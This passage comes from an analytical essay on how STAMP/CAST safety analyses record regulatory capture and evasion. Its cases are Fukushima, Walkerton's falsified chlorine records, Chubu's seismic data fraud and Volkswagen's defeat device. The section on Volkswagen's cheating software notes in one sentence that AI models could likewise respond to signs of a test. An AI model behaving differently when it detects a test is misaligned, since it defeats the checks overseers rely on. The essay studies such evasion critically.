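Uesako drew the control structure twice, once as its designers planned it and once as it actually worked. In the planned version, TEPCO's head office controls the plant by upgrading it and training its operators, and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulates TEPCO. NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. To compensate, the separate Nuclear Safety Commission checked NISA's work and could send it recommendations through the prime minister.

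Uesako based the responsibilities of NISA and TEPCO on principles from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under these principles, a regulator must be independent of the companies it licenses and free from undue pressure. TEPCO's list covers competence, procedures, design and the control of radioactive material. Its closest item to a duty to be candid with NISA in normal times is a general duty to provide "adequate training and information". Under these lists, NISA had to resist pressure, but TEPCO had no duty to refrain from applying it. An analyst who starts from them will tend to record successful pressure as the regulator's failure.

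### Pressure as the regulator's context

Uesako covers many more organisations than the offshore and banking analysts did. The entries that bear most on influence are these, in shortened form:

| Controller | Unsafe control actions | Context |
|---|---|---|
| TEPCO's head office | Did not protect the plant against huge tsunamis; trained staff poorly; responded badly to the emergency and disclosed too little | Old licensing standards; no live data from the plant after the tsunami |
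| NISA | Did not supervise the industry properly | TEPCO pressed for later rules and softer criteria, using its superior information and its closeness to METI |
| METI | Did not give NISA independence or enough expertise | National policy favoured regular staff transfers |
| Nuclear Safety Commission | Did not check regulations or set effective policy | Ministries supplied most of its staff; the industry affected its decisions |
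| Scientists | Were slow to study nuclear safety | Power companies did not welcome research that might make the public doubt their reactors |

The analysis lists the industry's influence in the context of three other groups, but not among TEPCO's unsafe control actions. METI also weakened NISA, and the analysis does count its part as an unsafe control action. It probably treats the two differently because METI was above NISA in the diagram and had authority over it, while TEPCO was below NISA and had none.

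Uesako treats TEPCO's pressure on NISA as context. If he had instead written that TEPCO's head office pressed NISA to postpone rules on tsunamis, he would have had to ask who decided to do so, what they expected NISA to do, and why it seemed reasonable to them. His second diagram comes closer to treating influence as an action. It adds the labels "Pressure" and "Influence", and its key includes bold arrows for "unplanned (and undesirable) actions". But his summary table of unsafe control actions omits the pressure.

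The entries on TEPCO's beliefs have a similar gap. Sakae Muto, an executive vice president, said that measures against natural disasters had "no urgency" because such disasters happened less than once a century and a reactor's life was shorter than that. Uesako rightly records this as a flaw in TEPCO's mental model. Unit 1 had been in service for forty years when the accident happened, and a disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 33 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of happening at least once in that time.

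However, TEPCO had better information than Muto's remark suggests. In 2006, the company learned from a study group NISA had helped set up that it had no basis for assuming a large tsunami was extremely unlikely, and that one could cut off all power at the plant. Uesako lists this knowledge under context because the entry for beliefs is for mistaken ones. Together, the two entries suggest that TEPCO knew enough to investigate but put it off. The power companies' federation did not plan to begin evaluating tsunami risks until 2015. TEPCO started a working group on tsunamis in August 2010, so it wasn't ignoring the danger entirely, but it had not taken sufficient measures by the following March.

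### Standards that existing reactors could meet

NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission involved the power companies early in drafting regulations. They then set standards that every existing reactor could meet, so no company had to close one. This let the companies postpone measures against tsunamis and station blackout, the loss of a plant's alternating-current power.

METI had its own reasons to want such standards, and it controlled NISA's budget and staff. Career officials moved between the ministry and the agency every two or three years, so they had little time to become experts. A regulator who forced a reactor to close would also soon be working again for the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission above NISA sometimes took instructions from it and could not investigate or punish companies. The government nevertheless argued that NISA was independent enough because it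 was more independent than its predecessors and had the commission above it.

A guideline on station blackout shows how hard it is to say whose influence mattered. As revised in 1990, it required a reactor to stay safe during a "short-term" loss of power, which in practice had meant thirty minutes or less since 1977. Uesako attributes the rule's survival to bureaucratic respect for precedent, and quotes someone involved who had trusted the senior colleagues who wrote it. Haruki Madarame, the commission's chairman, was harsher about Japanese standards in general. He told the Diet, Japan's parliament, in February 2012 that while the rest of the world improved its standards, "we wasted our time coming up with excuses" for not meeting them (quoted in Kingston, *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis*). Madarame's account implies that people had already decided what they wanted to conclude,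 but the people Uesako describes may never have considered the question.

Neither account shows that TEPCO asked for the thirty-minute limit. Carpenter and Moss's standard would require evidence that the industry's pressure changed a particular decision. Uesako documents pressure and weak rules, but METI's interests, the shortage of experts and officials' fear of lawsuits could also have produced them.

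He describes two TEPCO practices that reinforced each other, though he never connects them. TEPCO maintained that measures against severe accidents should follow national policy and need not go beyond what the government required. That position would be defensible under a strict and independent regulator, but TEPCO also pressed the government to require less, so it helped set the limit of its own duty. In 1992 the commission let the companies decide whether to take such measures. A decade later, the companies had considered only accidents that began inside a plant.

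Tohoku Electric, which had the same regulator as TEPCO, built its Onagawa plant 14.7 metres above sea level, although past tsunamis in the region had averaged about three metres. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake's epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi, yet it shut down safely. This compares only two companies, and Tohoku Electric had long been more aware of tsunamis. But lax regulation alone can't explain why TEPCO did the minimum and Tohoku Electric did more.

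### From pressure to a shared belief

Uesako's section on flawed communication and coordination covers agencies with overlapping duties and the confusion after the earthquake. For example, Fukushima Prefecture ordered everyone within two kilometres of the plant to leave, and half an hour later the national government, unaware of this, ordered out everyone within three kilometres. The section does not mention industry pressure. An analyst looking for failures to cooperate could easily miss TEPCO's influence, because it came from a close relationship that worked well for both sides.

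His account of the deeper causes emphasises a shared belief rather than pressure. This belief was the "Safety Myth" that nothing could go wrong in Japan's nuclear sector. Power companies, regulators, nuclear experts and subsidised local governments all depended on the existing reactors, and people called this group the "Nuclear Village". Its members tacitly agreed that shutting down reactors was a greater risk than an accident caused by doing nothing.

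The myth began as a way to reassure the public. Japan had suffered two atomic bombings, and many people lived near the proposed sites, so the promoters of nuclear power told them that the plants were safe. When a lawsuit over the Ikata plant came to trial in 1978, the government used documents to defend the plant's safety. Inspectors then concentrated on paperwork showing that each piece of hardware was sound, which left them less time to think about severe accidents. New rules for severe accidents would also have implied that the old rules were inadequate, contrary to what the government had argued in court.

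Uesako shows this process in a causal loop diagram like those in the Vioxx study. The diagram includes the risk of lawsuits, the regulators' workload and resistance to changes in local disaster plans. It has no variable for pressure from power companies, although he writes elsewhere that TEPCO pressed the regulators strongly.

People felt obliged to repeat some of the myth, whatever they believed. At a meeting on tsunamis in July 2000, a power industry representative said it was difficult to admit publicly that a larger tsunami than expected might come, because plants had to be built never to release radioactivity. The speaker evidently understood that such a tsunami was possible. NISA was also reluctant to plan for a natural disaster that caused a nuclear one, because this would contradict what it had told local governments. Better information would not have changed either position, since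 both were avoiding the consequences of admitting a risk.

The clearest case of concealment is in Uesako's discussion of TEPCO's safety culture. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked at Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric, told the regulator about a cracked steam dryer that he believed TEPCO was hiding. NISA illegally gave TEPCO his name, told the company to inspect its own reactors, and let it keep running them for two years. Investigators eventually found that executives had hidden far more serious damage, including cracks in the shrouds that surround reactor cores.

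Uesako cites this as an example of a "culture of denial", Leveson's term for one in which people dismiss credible warnings. The term fits part of the episode, but the executives who hid cracks knew about them, so the concealment was evasion. NISA made it easier by exposing the informant and leaving the inspection to TEPCO. Neither TEPCO's nor NISA's list of unsafe control actions includes the concealment. Uesako also describes a slower decline, close to Rasmussen's drift, in which competition in the electricity market led TEPCO to cut costs and outsource repairs.

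### The parliamentary finding of collusion

The Diet's investigation commission, led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, was harsher. In Uesako's summary, it concluded in 2012 that the accident resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and from their lack of governance. Uesako objects that the commission's report concentrates on blaming TEPCO and the regulator and has relatively little on other factors.

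His analysis adds causes unrelated to collusion. General Electric, for instance, designed Unit 1 to withstand a tornado and therefore put its emergency generators in the basement, where the tsunami flooded them. But he relies heavily on the commission for industry influence, citing its main report for TEPCO's pressure, the companies' part in drafting standards, and what TEPCO learned about tsunamis in 2006.

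Uesako's analysis presents the same evidence differently because CAST examines one controller at a time. Collusion involves several parties, so the analysis splits it into separate entries for a weak regulator, a ministry that followed its usual staffing policy and a company that misjudged tsunamis. Each entry may be accurate, but a reader could miss that the three were accommodating one another.

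A finding of collusion also requires more evidence than a finding of pressure, because it implies that officials knowingly cooperated. Madarame's testimony supports a finding of collusion for the Nuclear Safety Commission, but the person who sincerely trusted the blackout guideline is evidence against it, at least for that rule. The choice of finding also affects the remedy, because better training might correct a shared mistake, while people who knowingly protect each other need to be separated.

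### Concealment and pressure as future hazards

The second half of the thesis uses STPA to identify hazards in the system that Japan set up after the accident. These hazards are either physical, such as a reactor overheating, or related to evacuation, such as residents not getting away in time. Industry influence appears again as a possible reason for the new regulator to fail.

| How the regulator might fail | Safety requirement |
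|---|---|
| A power company conceals the state of its plant | Inspect every plant periodically and keep enough expertise to recognise the risks |
| Outsiders press the regulator to delay or not enforce rules | Have enough resources and be "immune from outside pressures" |
| A power company does not fully comply | Explain the rules clearly and check compliance periodically |

Uesako thus includes evasion explicitly, which improves on his accident analysis. But he still treats concealment only as a cause of the regulator's unsafe control actions. The head office's own unsafe control actions concern upgrades and training, and he attributes them to ignorance, mistaken beliefs, shortages of money, time or staff, and poor execution. None of these scenarios has the head office hiding a danger because it expects to gain.

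The requirement that the regulator be immune from pressure doesn't specify how to achieve this. Periodic inspections would detect a plant's decline, but a firm that wants to hide problems can prepare for them. Elsewhere, Uesako suggests that companies use surprise inspections and randomised content to keep staff training from becoming routine. The regulator could use the same methods when inspecting the company.

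His most useful recommendation against concealment is a "bypassing" loop that would let power company staff report problems anonymously to the regulator when managers would not listen. This would give the regulator information that managers do not control. He also wants scientists and the IAEA to act as a "watchdog over nuclear safety". He says companies and the government should work with them but "should not collude with them". He does not explain how to prevent collusion.

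### The regulator since 2012

In September 2012, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. It is attached to the environment ministry instead of METI, and the Diet must approve the appointment of its chairperson and four commissioners. A "no-return rule" bars its staff from transferring to government bodies that promote nuclear power, which removes the main career incentive NISA's officials had to please METI.

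The NRA can also apply new standards to old reactors. The reforms originally limited a reactor to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20 years. Uesako's diagram of the new system adds a line for what the regulator learns about plants from its own inspections. The diagram has no successor to the commission that was supposed to check the regulator, though he recommends that a third party check it.

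An IAEA team reported in January 2016 that the NRA had shown independence and transparency but needed more technical competence. This assessment helps because it does not come from Uesako, who worked for the environment ministry. More recent evidence is mixed. In August 2026 the NRA extended the deadlines for anti-terrorism facilities that its rules require at nuclear plants. *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the extension averted at least one shutdown. The extension resembles NISA's unwillingness to set standards that would close reactors, but an analyst could not call it capture without knowing whether the companies had pressed for it and whether the NRA had good technical reasons to grant it.

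There is much more evidence about Chubu Electric, which applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant. A very large earthquake is expected in the area, so Chubu had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might face. Chubu told the NRA it had generated 20 sets of seismic waves and chosen the one closest to the average. A committee of outside lawyers found that staff had first picked the wave they wanted and then selected the other 19 to make it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

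Suppose calculations done honestly produce waves with strengths from 600 to 1,400, averaging 1,000. A company that wants a figure of 800 can pick a wave of that strength and add 19 others averaging about 800. Every wave may be a genuine result, and a regulator who checks the arithmetic will find no mistake. The deception works only if the regulator doesn't see the waves the company left out.

The committee found misconduct in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments and had too little material to judge the other 17 (张, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, 2026). The falsification began by about 2012, and senior managers dismissed whistleblowers' concerns in 2019 and 2021 (World Nuclear News, *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units*, 2026). Top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the slow review (ABC News, *Japanese utility execs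 resign over falsified quake safety data*, 2026). Another whistleblower's tip led to months of investigation, and the NRA suspended the review in December 2025.

The NRA had kept Chubu waiting for more than a decade, which a captured regulator would be unlikely to do. However, its review missed the falsification until an insider came forward. The reforms made the regulator harder to influence but left it dependent on companies' data, and a company that can't get a rule softened may have more reason to falsify the evidence that it complies. The case also supports Uesako's argument that warnings need a way to bypass management, since Chubu's managers had already rejected two internal warnings.

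Chubu's president and chairman resigned in September 2026, and the company withdrew its applications. In November it gave the industry minister an improvement plan and announced discipline for seven former executives. It asked Satoru Katsuno, who was president at the time of the misconduct, to voluntarily return half of six months' pay (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026). On 1 December, 张 relayed Japanese media reports that the NRA's staff had put the breach in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty was likely before the end of the year.

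Chubu intends to apply again. The NRA could then require Chubu to submit every wave it generates, or could itself choose the conditions for the calculations.

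## Falsified evidence: Walkerton's water records and Volkswagen's emissions tests

Chubu Electric gave its regulator genuine calculations but left out those that would have undermined the result. For more than twenty years, the operators of the water system in Walkerton, a small town in Ontario, recorded chlorine readings they had never taken. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pollute much less during emissions tests than on the road, so the regulator's measurements were accurate but didn't reflect normal driving. A regulator can catch both invented readings and rigged tests, but it needs different methods for each.

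### The outbreak at Walkerton

In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria, including a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, from farm manure into Well 5, a shallow well that supplied Walkerton's drinking water. Seven people died and more than 2,300 became ill, in a town of 4,800.

The municipality owned the water system and a public utilities commission ran it, with Stan Koebel as general manager and his brother Frank as foreman. Operators add chlorine to water to kill bacteria, then measure the residual, which is the chlorine still present after a set time. Contamination uses up chlorine, so a falling residual is a warning. Ontario's Ministry of the Environment wanted the operators to measure the residual every day and keep it at 0.5 milligrams per litre or more after 15 minutes.

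Walkerton's operators measured the chlorine residual in the water about once a week, according to *The Role of the Public Utilities Commission Operators*, part of the report of the province's Walkerton Inquiry. They added too little chlorine and nearly always wrote 0.5 or 0.75 for the residual on the daily sheet. Nine readings that ministry inspectors took in the 1990s averaged 0.27 and never exceeded 0.40. For his 1998 report to the ministry, Stan Koebel averaged the invented figures and got 0.60. The operators also filled sample bottles at whichever tap was convenient and labelled them as coming from somewhere else.

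On 13 May, Frank Koebel visited Well 5 and recorded a false chlorine level without measuring it. A measurement would almost certainly have shown that no chlorine was left. Daily measurement would probably not have prevented the outbreak but would very likely have made it much smaller.

On 17 May a private laboratory told Stan Koebel that water samples taken two days earlier contained *E. coli*. On 19 May, when the local public health office asked about the water, he said he thought it was "okay". The office did not warn residents to boil their water until 21 May. The Walkerton Inquiry estimates that an honest answer would have spared 300 to 400 people from illness. Koebel was trying to hide that he had let Well 7 run without a chlorinator. He had his brother rewrite that well's records, although Well 7 was not the source of the contamination.

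Walkerton's operators falsified records to save a little work and avoid trouble with the ministry, and Stan Koebel later lied to avoid exposure. When asked why they mislabelled samples, he answered "complacency" and Frank said he "didn't need the aggravation". Residents sometimes complained about the taste of chlorine. The operators thought the water was clean and often drank it untreated, so they did not mean to endanger anyone. Profit does not explain what they did, because the utility was public and had large reserves, and there is no evidence that its elected commissioners ever refused money for training. An analyst who looked for evasion only where it was profitable would miss this case.

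### How the STAMP analysis represents the deception

Leveson, Daouk and colleagues (2003), in *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Safety Engineering*, analysed the outbreak with a control structure that extends from the federal government down to the wells. Their entries for four of the controllers, in shortened form, are these:

| Controller | Inadequate control actions | Context | Mental model flaws |
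|---|---|---|---|
| Local operators | Did not measure chlorine on most days; made fictitious entries; misstated where samples came from | Lacked training | Thought untreated water was safe; thought convenience was an acceptable basis for sampling |
| Utility's management | Did not report bad test results when asked; did not fix problems that inspectors found | Complaints about the taste of chlorine; bad practices 20 years old | Did not understand the danger of bacteria; did not think guidelines were a high priority |
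| Local health unit | Issued its warning late and not widely enough | Illness outside the town; latest water report over two years old | Thought Stan Koebel was telling the truth |
| Ministry of the Environment | Relied on voluntary compliance; did not follow up inspections | Budget and staff cuts | Wrong about how far utilities complied; some staff did not know *E. coli* could kill |

The table lists the operators' deception among their inadequate control actions, whereas Uesako's lists for TEPCO omit the company's concealment. It also includes the health unit's mistaken belief that Koebel was truthful. Classifying the deception as a control action is slightly awkward in STAMP's notation, since a false logbook entry is feedback, not a command. *Applying STAMP in Accident Analysis*, a shorter paper on the same outbreak by Leveson, Daouk and colleagues, uses the double label "inadequate 'actuator'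 operation, incorrect feedback" to cover both the shortage of chlorine and the false records.

The operators' belief in the table that untreated water was safe would explain why they added so little chlorine, but not why they wrote 0.5 on the sheets. They wrote it because they knew the ministry wanted 0.5. Stan Koebel testified that two inspection reports had made the requirement abundantly clear. The operators had also learned from experience that the ministry was unlikely to challenge the entries. The table omits both of these beliefs, which were correct.

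Leveson and colleagues come closer when they suggest that weak enforcement may have led the brothers to think the ministry's recommendations were unimportant "even to the MOE". Their shorter paper labels this a flawed mental model. This belief was a poor guide to the health risk, but it predicted the ministry's behaviour fairly well. In 1998 an inspector found *E. coli* in treated water and too little chlorine. The ministry threatened a legal order if the utility did not take more samples, but never issued one. Koebel promised in writing to keep the chlorine residual at 0.5, without intending to, and the ministry thanked him for his "cooperation and attention". He later testified that the utility would have fixed the problems if it had received an order.

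The 2003 analysis also includes a system dynamics diagram, like those in the Vioxx study, with variables for operators' fear of punishment and the truthfulness of their reports. Leveson and colleagues write that fear led Koebel to lie about the test results. They add that compliance counterbalances this fear, presumably because an operator who follows the rules has less to hide, and that compliance depends on government oversight. This implies that heavier penalties may persuade some operators to add enough chlorine but also give those who have already cut corners more reason to lie. The later version, in an appendix to *Engineering a Safer World*, keeps the tables almost unchanged but leaves out this diagram, the only part of the analysis that treats honesty as something that can vary.

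### The ministry's cuts and the missing laboratory reports

Much of the analysis concerns the provincial government, which cut the ministry's budget by 42 per cent after 1995 and laid off 900 of the 2,400 staff who monitored and enforced environmental rules. In 1996 it closed the public laboratories that tested towns' water. These had sent bad results to officials as well as to the operators. Only a guideline covered this reporting, which was adequate while the government ran the laboratories.

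The private laboratory that Walkerton hired in May 2000 did not know about the guideline and considered its results confidential, so it sent them only to the utility. The health minister had foreseen this danger in 1997 and asked the environment minister to make reporting compulsory, but the environment minister declined, saying the guideline was enough. Leveson and colleagues attribute the lack of a binding rule partly to an "anti-regulatory culture" in the province. Pereira and colleagues applied the same phrase to BP, but Leveson and colleagues support it with examples, such as a Red Tape Commission that the government created to reduce reporting requirements.

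The closure removed a source of information that Koebel did not control. When he said the water was okay, the health unit had no laboratory report to compare with his answer. The Walkerton Inquiry concluded that if the law had required laboratories to notify officials, the health unit would have issued its warning by 19 May. It would have acted by the same date if Koebel had been honest. A reporting rule would therefore have protected residents from his lie even if nobody had detected it.

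The laboratory was independent, but the operators still chose what went into the bottles. Three of the samples from 15 May were labelled as coming from Well 7 or an address in town, though they most likely came from the utility's workshop, near Well 5. The laboratory correctly found contamination, but the labels gave the wrong locations.

Better information would not have been enough unless the ministry was willing to use it. Between January and April 2000, Walkerton's previous laboratory told the ministry five times that it had found coliform bacteria, a sign that surface water was getting into the supply. Each time, officials phoned the utility and accepted its assurances. The daily sheets were also poorly forged, since real residuals vary and it is virtually impossible to get the same figure every day for a month. As early as 1979, an inspector measured 0.3 where the operators had recorded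 0.5. Later staff cuts help explain why nobody followed up the 1998 inspection, but the ministry missed this discrepancy long before the cuts.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

American regulators certify a new car model partly on a laboratory test, in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments analyse its exhaust. Using the same schedule for every model makes the results comparable, but it also means manufacturers know exactly what a test looks like.

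Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, air pollutants that harm people's lungs. Cutting these emissions can reduce a car's performance or fuel economy and wear out parts of the exhaust system. Some Volkswagens also used a fluid called AdBlue to treat their exhaust, about five gallons every 10,000 miles, according to eWeek's *Volkswagen Emission Test Scheme Probably Not Industry's Only Case*. Volkswagen could avoid some of these drawbacks by fully treating the exhaust only during tests.

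Volkswagen's engine software recognised when a car was being tested. UC San Diego reports that researchers led by Kirill Levchenko examined 900 versions of the code and found that 400 contained information for getting around emissions tests. A label in the code, "acoustic condition", suggested that it controlled engine noise. The code could store up to ten profiles of possible tests, and when the car's behaviour matched one, the software turned on the full emissions controls. Some versions also checked the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers.

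In normal driving, the affected 2.0-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The excess varied with the vehicle, engine and route, according to BTW Media.

Outside researchers found the gap without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European regulators how clean American diesels were. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with portable instruments attached to their exhaust pipes. The engineers reported in 2014 that, on the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the laboratory test on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit on the road, which made it unlikely that the instruments were faulty or that no diesel could meet the limit in ordinary traffic.

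Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars to update their software. Engineers in California then devised a special test and found that the update had only partly reduced emissions, according to eWeek. Regulators threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had used a defeat device, the legal term for equipment that weakens emissions controls outside tests.

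In March 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to federal charges of conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars by means of false statements, and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. Civil settlements had already cost it almost $15 billion, according to the University of Michigan. BTW Media considers the plea the strongest account of events inside the company. In it, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors had realised in about 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the coming American emissions limits and sell well enough.

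Regulators had dealt with a similar Volkswagen device decades earlier. In 1973 the company used temperature sensors to switch off emissions controls, then paid $120,000 to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site.

### Drawing Volkswagen's control loop

There appears to be no published STAMP or CAST analysis of the Volkswagen case, but the record contains enough to sketch one. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is above Volkswagen in the control structure and controls it through emissions limits, certificates, recalls and penalties. The EPA receives Volkswagen's applications for certification and the results of laboratory tests. The engine software is below Volkswagen and controls how the exhaust is treated.

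| Entry | EPA | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Certify only cars that meet the limits | Build cars that meet the limits; disclose software that changes the emissions controls |
| Context | Needed a standard test to compare models | Stricter limits; a plan to sell more diesels in America |
| Unsafe control actions | Certified cars that broke the limits on the road | Ordered software that weakened the controls outside tests; certified the cars falsely; hid the cause after the 2014 report |
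| Beliefs | Cars that pass on rollers are also reasonably clean on the road (false) | The EPA will use a test that software can recognise (true for years) |

The order for the software fits easily among Volkswagen's unsafe control actions. The beliefs are harder to fit into the analysis, because only the EPA was mistaken about what the cars emitted, while Volkswagen's engineers knew. The engine software is also a controller with its own process model, into which the engineers had built their forecast of the regulator's behaviour. That model included whether a test was in progress, and it was usually right about that.

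### Sensor error and arranged feedback

Suppose the legal limit for a pollutant is 1 unit and a car really emits 1.2. The regulator's instrument is unreliable, with a typical error of 0.4 in either direction, so a single test could easily show a pass. The instrument's errors have nothing to do with the car, so they tend to cancel out over many tests. The typical error of an average of *n* tests is

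0.4 / √*n*

After 16 tests it is 0.1, and the average will correctly show a violation about 98 times in 100.

Now suppose that the instrument is perfect, but a car emits 0.8 during the standard test and 20 on the road. Every test gives 0.8, because every test switches on the controls that produce the low reading. Repeating the test makes the regulator more confident in a figure that is 25 times too low, and the gap of 19.2 between road and test stays the same for any *n*.

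Arranged feedback differs from a sensor error in that the measurement is accurate, but somebody has changed the process for the measurement. Like arranged feedback, some sensor errors persist when the measurement is repeated. A technician can detect that an instrument always reads 0.3 too low by testing it on a gas of known composition, but Volkswagen's cars would still have passed with a properly checked instrument.

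| What is wrong | Does repeating the same test help? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Random instrument error | Yes | More readings |
| An instrument that always reads low | No | A check against a known sample |
| Invented entries in a log | No, if the same people keep the log | A reading that somebody else takes |
| A process that behaves differently during tests | No | A measurement that the process cannot distinguish from normal use |

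Most of Walkerton's false records were entries that the operators invented, hundreds of them a year. The ministry could learn less from all of these than from the nine readings its inspectors took. But Stan Koebel also tried to influence what the inspectors would find. The ministry gave about a week's notice of an inspection, and before the one in 1991 he tried to make sure that the chlorine was set high enough, but the inspector measured only 0.3 and 0.35. Unannounced visits would probably have produced even lower readings, but the announced ones had already shown that the utility was breaking the guideline.

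During the outbreak, Koebel did something closer to what Volkswagen did. From 19 May, he flushed the pipes and added extra chlorine, then reported the recovering chlorine residuals to the health unit, which took some comfort from them. The Walkerton Inquiry believes he hoped new samples would come back clean before anyone learned about the old ones. Even if the residuals he reported were accurate, they could mislead the health unit, because they came from water he had just treated and not the water that had made people ill. Unlike Volkswagen's software, the extra chlorine was good for the public, and Koebel was right to add it, but he should not have withheld the earlier results.

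Road measurements worked because the cars' software ran as it did in ordinary driving. A car could pass only if it was clean in ordinary driving, which was the purpose of the limit. A laboratory test can achieve something similar if the software doesn't recognize it. California's special test still used rollers, but it repeated part of the standard schedule for longer than usual, and the emissions controls did not keep emissions low throughout. Software could eventually be programmed to recognize a road test too, if the route were fixed and published. The same problem can arise with anything that responds to signs of a test, including AI models that do so.

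Hills, cold weather and hard acceleration can all raise the emissions of a car without cheating software, so a gap between laboratory and road results does not prove deception. Volkswagen was able to blame technical faults for more than a year. The road measurements showed that the laboratory results were unrepresentative, but only the company's admission and the researchers' study of its code established why.

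## Where the analyses recorded evasion and capture

Nobody appears to have published a STAMP analysis of Volkswagen, but each of the other five cases has one. Together, these five analyses recorded evasion and capture in all six possible places, though no single analysis used all six.

| Analysis | Regulator's context | Company's process model | Company's unsafe control actions | Distorted feedback | Added line of influence | Loop that changes over time |
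|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon, by Pereira and colleagues | No pressures listed | "Anti-regulatory culture" | Did not meet MMS regulations | None | "Lobbies", as feedback to Congress | Controls adapt more slowly than the industry; no influence shown |
| Bear Stearns, by Spencer | Banks' political power, search for loopholes and higher pay | Nothing about the SEC | Nothing aimed at the SEC | Trade secrecy towards the market; deliberate misrepresentation ruled out | None | None; the erosion of a rule is the regulators' own action |
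| Vioxx, by Leveson and colleagues | Company pressure, user fees | A remark that companies have reason to avoid studies they must report | None in the paper | Ghostwriting and undisclosed interests in medical journals | "Industry group pressures", "user fees" | Company pressure and user fees as variables |
| Fukushima, by Uesako | TEPCO's pressure for later and softer rules | Nothing about NISA | Nothing aimed at NISA | Hidden cracks, discussed under safety culture | "Pressure" and "Influence" | "Safety Myth", with no variable for industry pressure |
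| Walkerton | Budget and staff cuts; no influence by the utility | Guidelines "not a high priority" | False readings, mislabelled samples, unreported results | The same false records | None | Fear of punishment and honest reporting, in the 2003 version |

The table leaves out Volkswagen because anyone who sketches its control loop with evasion in mind will fill most of the columns, and that wouldn't show what analysts do unprompted. Some blanks in the table are also weaker evidence than others. Pereira and colleagues had only six pages. Leveson and colleagues list entries for only one kind of controller, doctors, and refer readers to Couturier's thesis for the rest.

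### Why influence appears in the regulator's entry

Spencer, Uesako, and Leveson and colleagues all describe an industry influencing its regulator, and all record at least part of that influence in the regulator's context. The other two analyses don't contradict this. Pereira and colleagues listed no pressures on the MMS, and the ministry that oversaw Walkerton lost its staff because of its own government's cuts, not because of anything the water utility did.

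The order of work in CAST encourages this placement, because analysts work upwards from the physical process. When they reach the company, they ask how it managed its plant or its balance sheet. They consider its dealings with the regulator only when they reach the regulator, and by then they are explaining what the regulator did.

The list of responsibilities has a similar effect, because analysts usually find unsafe control actions by looking for duties that a controller failed to carry out. Pereira and colleagues gave BP a duty to obey the law and send operating information to the MMS, and recorded that it had failed to meet the agency's regulations. Spencer gave Bear Stearns duties to its shareholders and to the market, such as checking that its financial reports were accurate and combating rumours. She gave it no duties to the SEC, and none of the unsafe actions she lists for it concerns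 the SEC. These two lists and Uesako's list for TEPCO all lack a duty not to press the regulator for weaker rules, so an analyst would have to add one before calling such pressure an unsafe control action.

STAMP analyses can also record a company's own decisions as context. Uesako faults TEPCO's head office for disclosing too little during the emergency. As context, he gives the company's policy of disclosing what the law required or what it had confirmed, and withholding other information, especially if it was detrimental. The policy helps explain what head office staff did in March 2011, but Uesako doesn't ask who at TEPCO chose it or why.

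### Hostility, lobbying and forecasts

The analyses differ in where they record hostility to regulation. Pereira and colleagues list BP's "anti-regulatory culture" where a mistaken belief should go, but no other analysis does this for a company. The Walkerton analysis applies the same phrase to the provincial government. Spencer mentions that banks generally support easing regulation and records this as part of the regulators' context.

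Only Pereira and colleagues draw lobbying as feedback, following Leveson's general diagram of a regulated industry. Spencer and Uesako both reproduce that general diagram in their introductions but leave lobbying out of their own diagrams. The key to the Vioxx diagram has two kinds of line, control channels and information channels. "Industry group pressures" is awkward to draw as either, because a trade association has no authority over the government and is trying to do more than inform it.

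Uesako's bold arrows for unplanned and undesirable actions are more useful here. They can represent actions a company had no authority to take, as well as a government's conduct. One of the labels he added is "Intervention", apparently for the prime minister's office interfering directly with TEPCO during the emergency.

The analyses also often leave out the target of lobbying, because few of them examine the legislature. Pereira and colleagues include Congress in their diagram but give it no entries, and Uesako's diagrams omit Japan's parliament. Spencer lists political pressure for a laissez-faire policy and for wider home ownership among the regulators' circumstances, but doesn't identify a controller as the source of that pressure. Leveson and colleagues do better by including variables for the priorities of Congress and the president in their model of the FDA. All five analyses examine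 a regulator, but this doesn't show that STAMP analyses generally do, since a case without one would be no use for studying evasion or capture.

The analyses almost never record what companies expected their regulators to do, which is the most serious gap for anyone studying strategy. The Walkerton analysis comes closest. Its text suggests that the operators thought the ministry didn't take its own recommendations seriously.

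The definition of the process model is part of the problem. Leveson and colleagues describe a controller's process model as the information it needs to make safe decisions and, in an accident analysis, any flawed information that may have contributed to the accident. A manager's correct forecast of the next inspection fits neither description, because it isn't flawed and the manager doesn't need it to run the plant safely.

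The Vioxx loops look like the main exception, since they turn company pressure and user fees into variables. However, Leveson and colleagues explain that much of the information in these models is the same as in the controllers' context entries. Their analysis records the influence as context, as the others do, but also connects it to causes and effects. Spencer's table lists the banks' growing political power without giving a cause. In the Vioxx model, company pressure comes from the money the company expects to earn from the drug, and it makes the FDA less likely to recall the drug or change its label. An analyst can then ask what would weaken either connection.

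### What the analysts recommended

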